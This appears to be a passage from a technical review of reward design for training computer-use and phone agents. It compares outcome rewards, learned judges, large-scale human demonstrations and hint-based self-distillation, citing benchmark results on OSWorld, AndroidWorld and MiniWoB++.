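**ComputerRL** gives a reward of 1 to each correctly formatted action that contributes to a successful run, and 0 to every action in a failed run. To collect demonstrations, Lai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each task and kept the successful runs. When none of the models solved a task, the researchers had a model picked at random from a pool choose each action. Different models were good at different tasks, so together they completed some that no single model could.

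The agent could click, type, and call functions that a language model had written for common programs. The functions raised GPT-4o's success rate on OSWorld from 11.2% to 26.2% without additional training. An outcome reward works better on shorter tasks because errors have fewer chances to accumulate.

The agent's score stalled at 42.0% during reinforcement learning as its choices became less varied. Lai and colleagues then trained it to imitate a random selection of its own earlier successes. This barely changed its score, which was now 41.5%, but made its choices more varied again. A second round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.8%. A 9-billion-parameter GLM model trained with the same method reached 48.1%. Tasks that combine several programs remained the hardest. The 14-billion-parameter agent's success rate on them rose from 3.3% to 27.2%, compared with final rates between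 46% and 83% in the other categories.

Developers can also use the outcome test solely to select training data. *ENVS* (2026) describes searching for successful desktop runs, then training on those that pass the test. *EvoCUA* (2026) reports a score of 56.7% on OSWorld for an open model that learned mainly from artificial tasks with checkable results. Its use of online reinforcement learning was only preliminary. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes training a web research agent through end-to-end reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct solutions.

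### A written test or an 86% accurate judge

Outcome rewards are much less attractive when nobody has written a test for the task. Xu and colleagues had this problem with AndroidLab, a second phone benchmark, which has tests for its 138 evaluation tasks but no training tasks. They generated 1,103 training tasks and trained a vision-language model to judge whether each run had succeeded. The model was correct on 86% of 1,000 labeled runs.

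When Xu and colleagues trained an agent on both benchmarks at once, its reward rose more smoothly on AndroidWorld, where written tests supplied the reward, than on AndroidLab, where a judge did. They attribute the difference to the judge's errors, although the tasks also differed. The 7-billion-parameter agent gained 15.2 points on AndroidWorld and 3.8 on AndroidLab from reinforcement learning.

The 9-billion-parameter agent did better when it trained only on AndroidWorld, without the judge, and it still gained 8.6 points on AndroidLab. The two agents use different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that reliable rewards on one set of tasks can help more than unreliable rewards on the tasks of interest.

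As with judges of single steps, these errors do the most damage when successes are rare, because training then reinforces failed runs that the judge accepted by mistake.

### Large-scale imitation

Designers can also replace much of the reward with human data. For *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) collected over 2.4 million demonstrations of the 104 small web tasks in MiniWoB++ from 77 people, who spent about 6,300 hours in total. Their agent learned from the demonstrations and the benchmark's programmed rewards at the same time, with equal weight on each, and matched the average human score across the tasks.

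The agent needed both demonstrations and reinforcement learning to perform well. On the flight-booking task, it scored 0.87, the same as people, while an agent trained only on demonstrations scored 0.00. Agents trained only by reinforcement learning also did much worse overall. Using a thousandth of the demonstrations, or about six hours' worth, gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone, and performance kept improving with more demonstrations, up to the full dataset.

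The agent still depended on structured information about the page, and its performance fell by 75% without the interface tree. The tree was now part of the agent's input instead of being used to compute the reward.

People spent about 60 hours per task recording demonstrations, whereas the OSWorld team spent about two hours writing and checking each evaluation. Gur and colleagues' agent had already learned a flight form with a dense reward and no demonstrations, so for only a few tasks of this kind, writing the rewards would have taken less human time. Demonstrations make more sense when one agent learns many tasks, because skills learned on one task help with others. Humphreys and colleagues found that training on all 104 tasks together took far less practice per task than training on each separately.

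### Hints in place of a reward

*Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to give an agent detailed feedback at every step without designing a reward for the steps. The method, on-policy self-distillation, trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for each token (a word or part of one). The teacher is the same model with a hint in its prompt. The training is "on-policy" because it uses text the agent wrote in its own runs.

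The main stage works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task in an Android emulator.
2. A stronger model, Kimi-K3, writes two hints for each step. One explains what to do next, and the other lists what to remember for later, such as a phone number.
3. The agent's model reads each hint and computes how likely it would now be to write each token of the agent's original response.
4. Training moves the agent, without the hint, towards those probabilities.

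In one example, the agent made a wrong decision and gave the word "switch" a probability of 0.68. With the hint, the same model gave it 0.43, so training made that word less likely. This feedback applies to individual words, so it is denser than a reward for each step.

A model can benefit from hints only if it follows them, so an earlier stage trains this skill. Kimi-K3 finds a mistake in a run and supplies the correct action with an explanation. The agent then proposes actions with and without the explanation, and earns a reward for matching the correct one. This is a designed reward, like those for matching recorded actions. Without this stage, the final success rate on AndroidWorld was 55.2% instead of 67.2%.

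| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 17.9% |
| Imitating Kimi-K3 | 50.9% | 19.7% |
| GRPO, matching Kimi-K3's actions | 52.6% | 14.5% |
| Self-distillation, both stages | 67.2% | 25.6% |

MobileWorld is a harder phone benchmark. These results cover its 117 tasks that need only the graphical interface, and the improvement is about nine tasks.

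Feedback for each step was important. When Kimi-K3 wrote one set of hints for the whole run and the agent received it at every step, AndroidWorld success fell to 51.7%. Success also depended on the quality of the hints, ranging from 57.8% to 63.7% when three other models wrote them.

The method therefore replaces milestones, tests and reward amounts with a stronger model's advice. It still gives dense feedback, so it doesn't show that outcome rewards are enough. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare it with an outcome reward. The method needs a teacher that understands the task well enough to give useful hints.

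### Where outcome rewards fall short

Demonstrations and large groups both work only if some person or model can complete the task. If the agent almost never succeeds and has no demonstrations from a person or stronger model, an outcome reward gives it nothing to learn from. This happened on most tasks in *AppBuddy* when the agent trained without intermediate rewards. A small model can have the same problem on a task that a larger model completes easily.

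*Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) notes that the credit-assignment problem remains even when some attempts succeed, because every step in a run shares the same label. If a detour has no effect on whether the agent succeeds, its average advantage under GRPO is zero, so training doesn't consistently discourage it. MobileRL's length adjustment lowers the reward for the whole run but doesn't identify the wasted step.

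This may be why milestones beat an outcome reward in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, even though the untrained models there already succeeded fairly often.

An outcome reward can also penalize good work. If a website blocks the agent or a product is out of stock, the task fails however well the agent acted. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* therefore recommends two scores, one for how well the agent carried out each part of the task and one for whether it achieved the goal.

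Outcome tests are also in short supply. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) identify the shortage of training tasks with reliable automatic rewards as the main obstacle to this kind of training for computer-use agents. Sun and colleagues add that many tasks in real use have no checkable outcome. For a request such as "make these slides look better," the designer would need a judge even to reward the final result.
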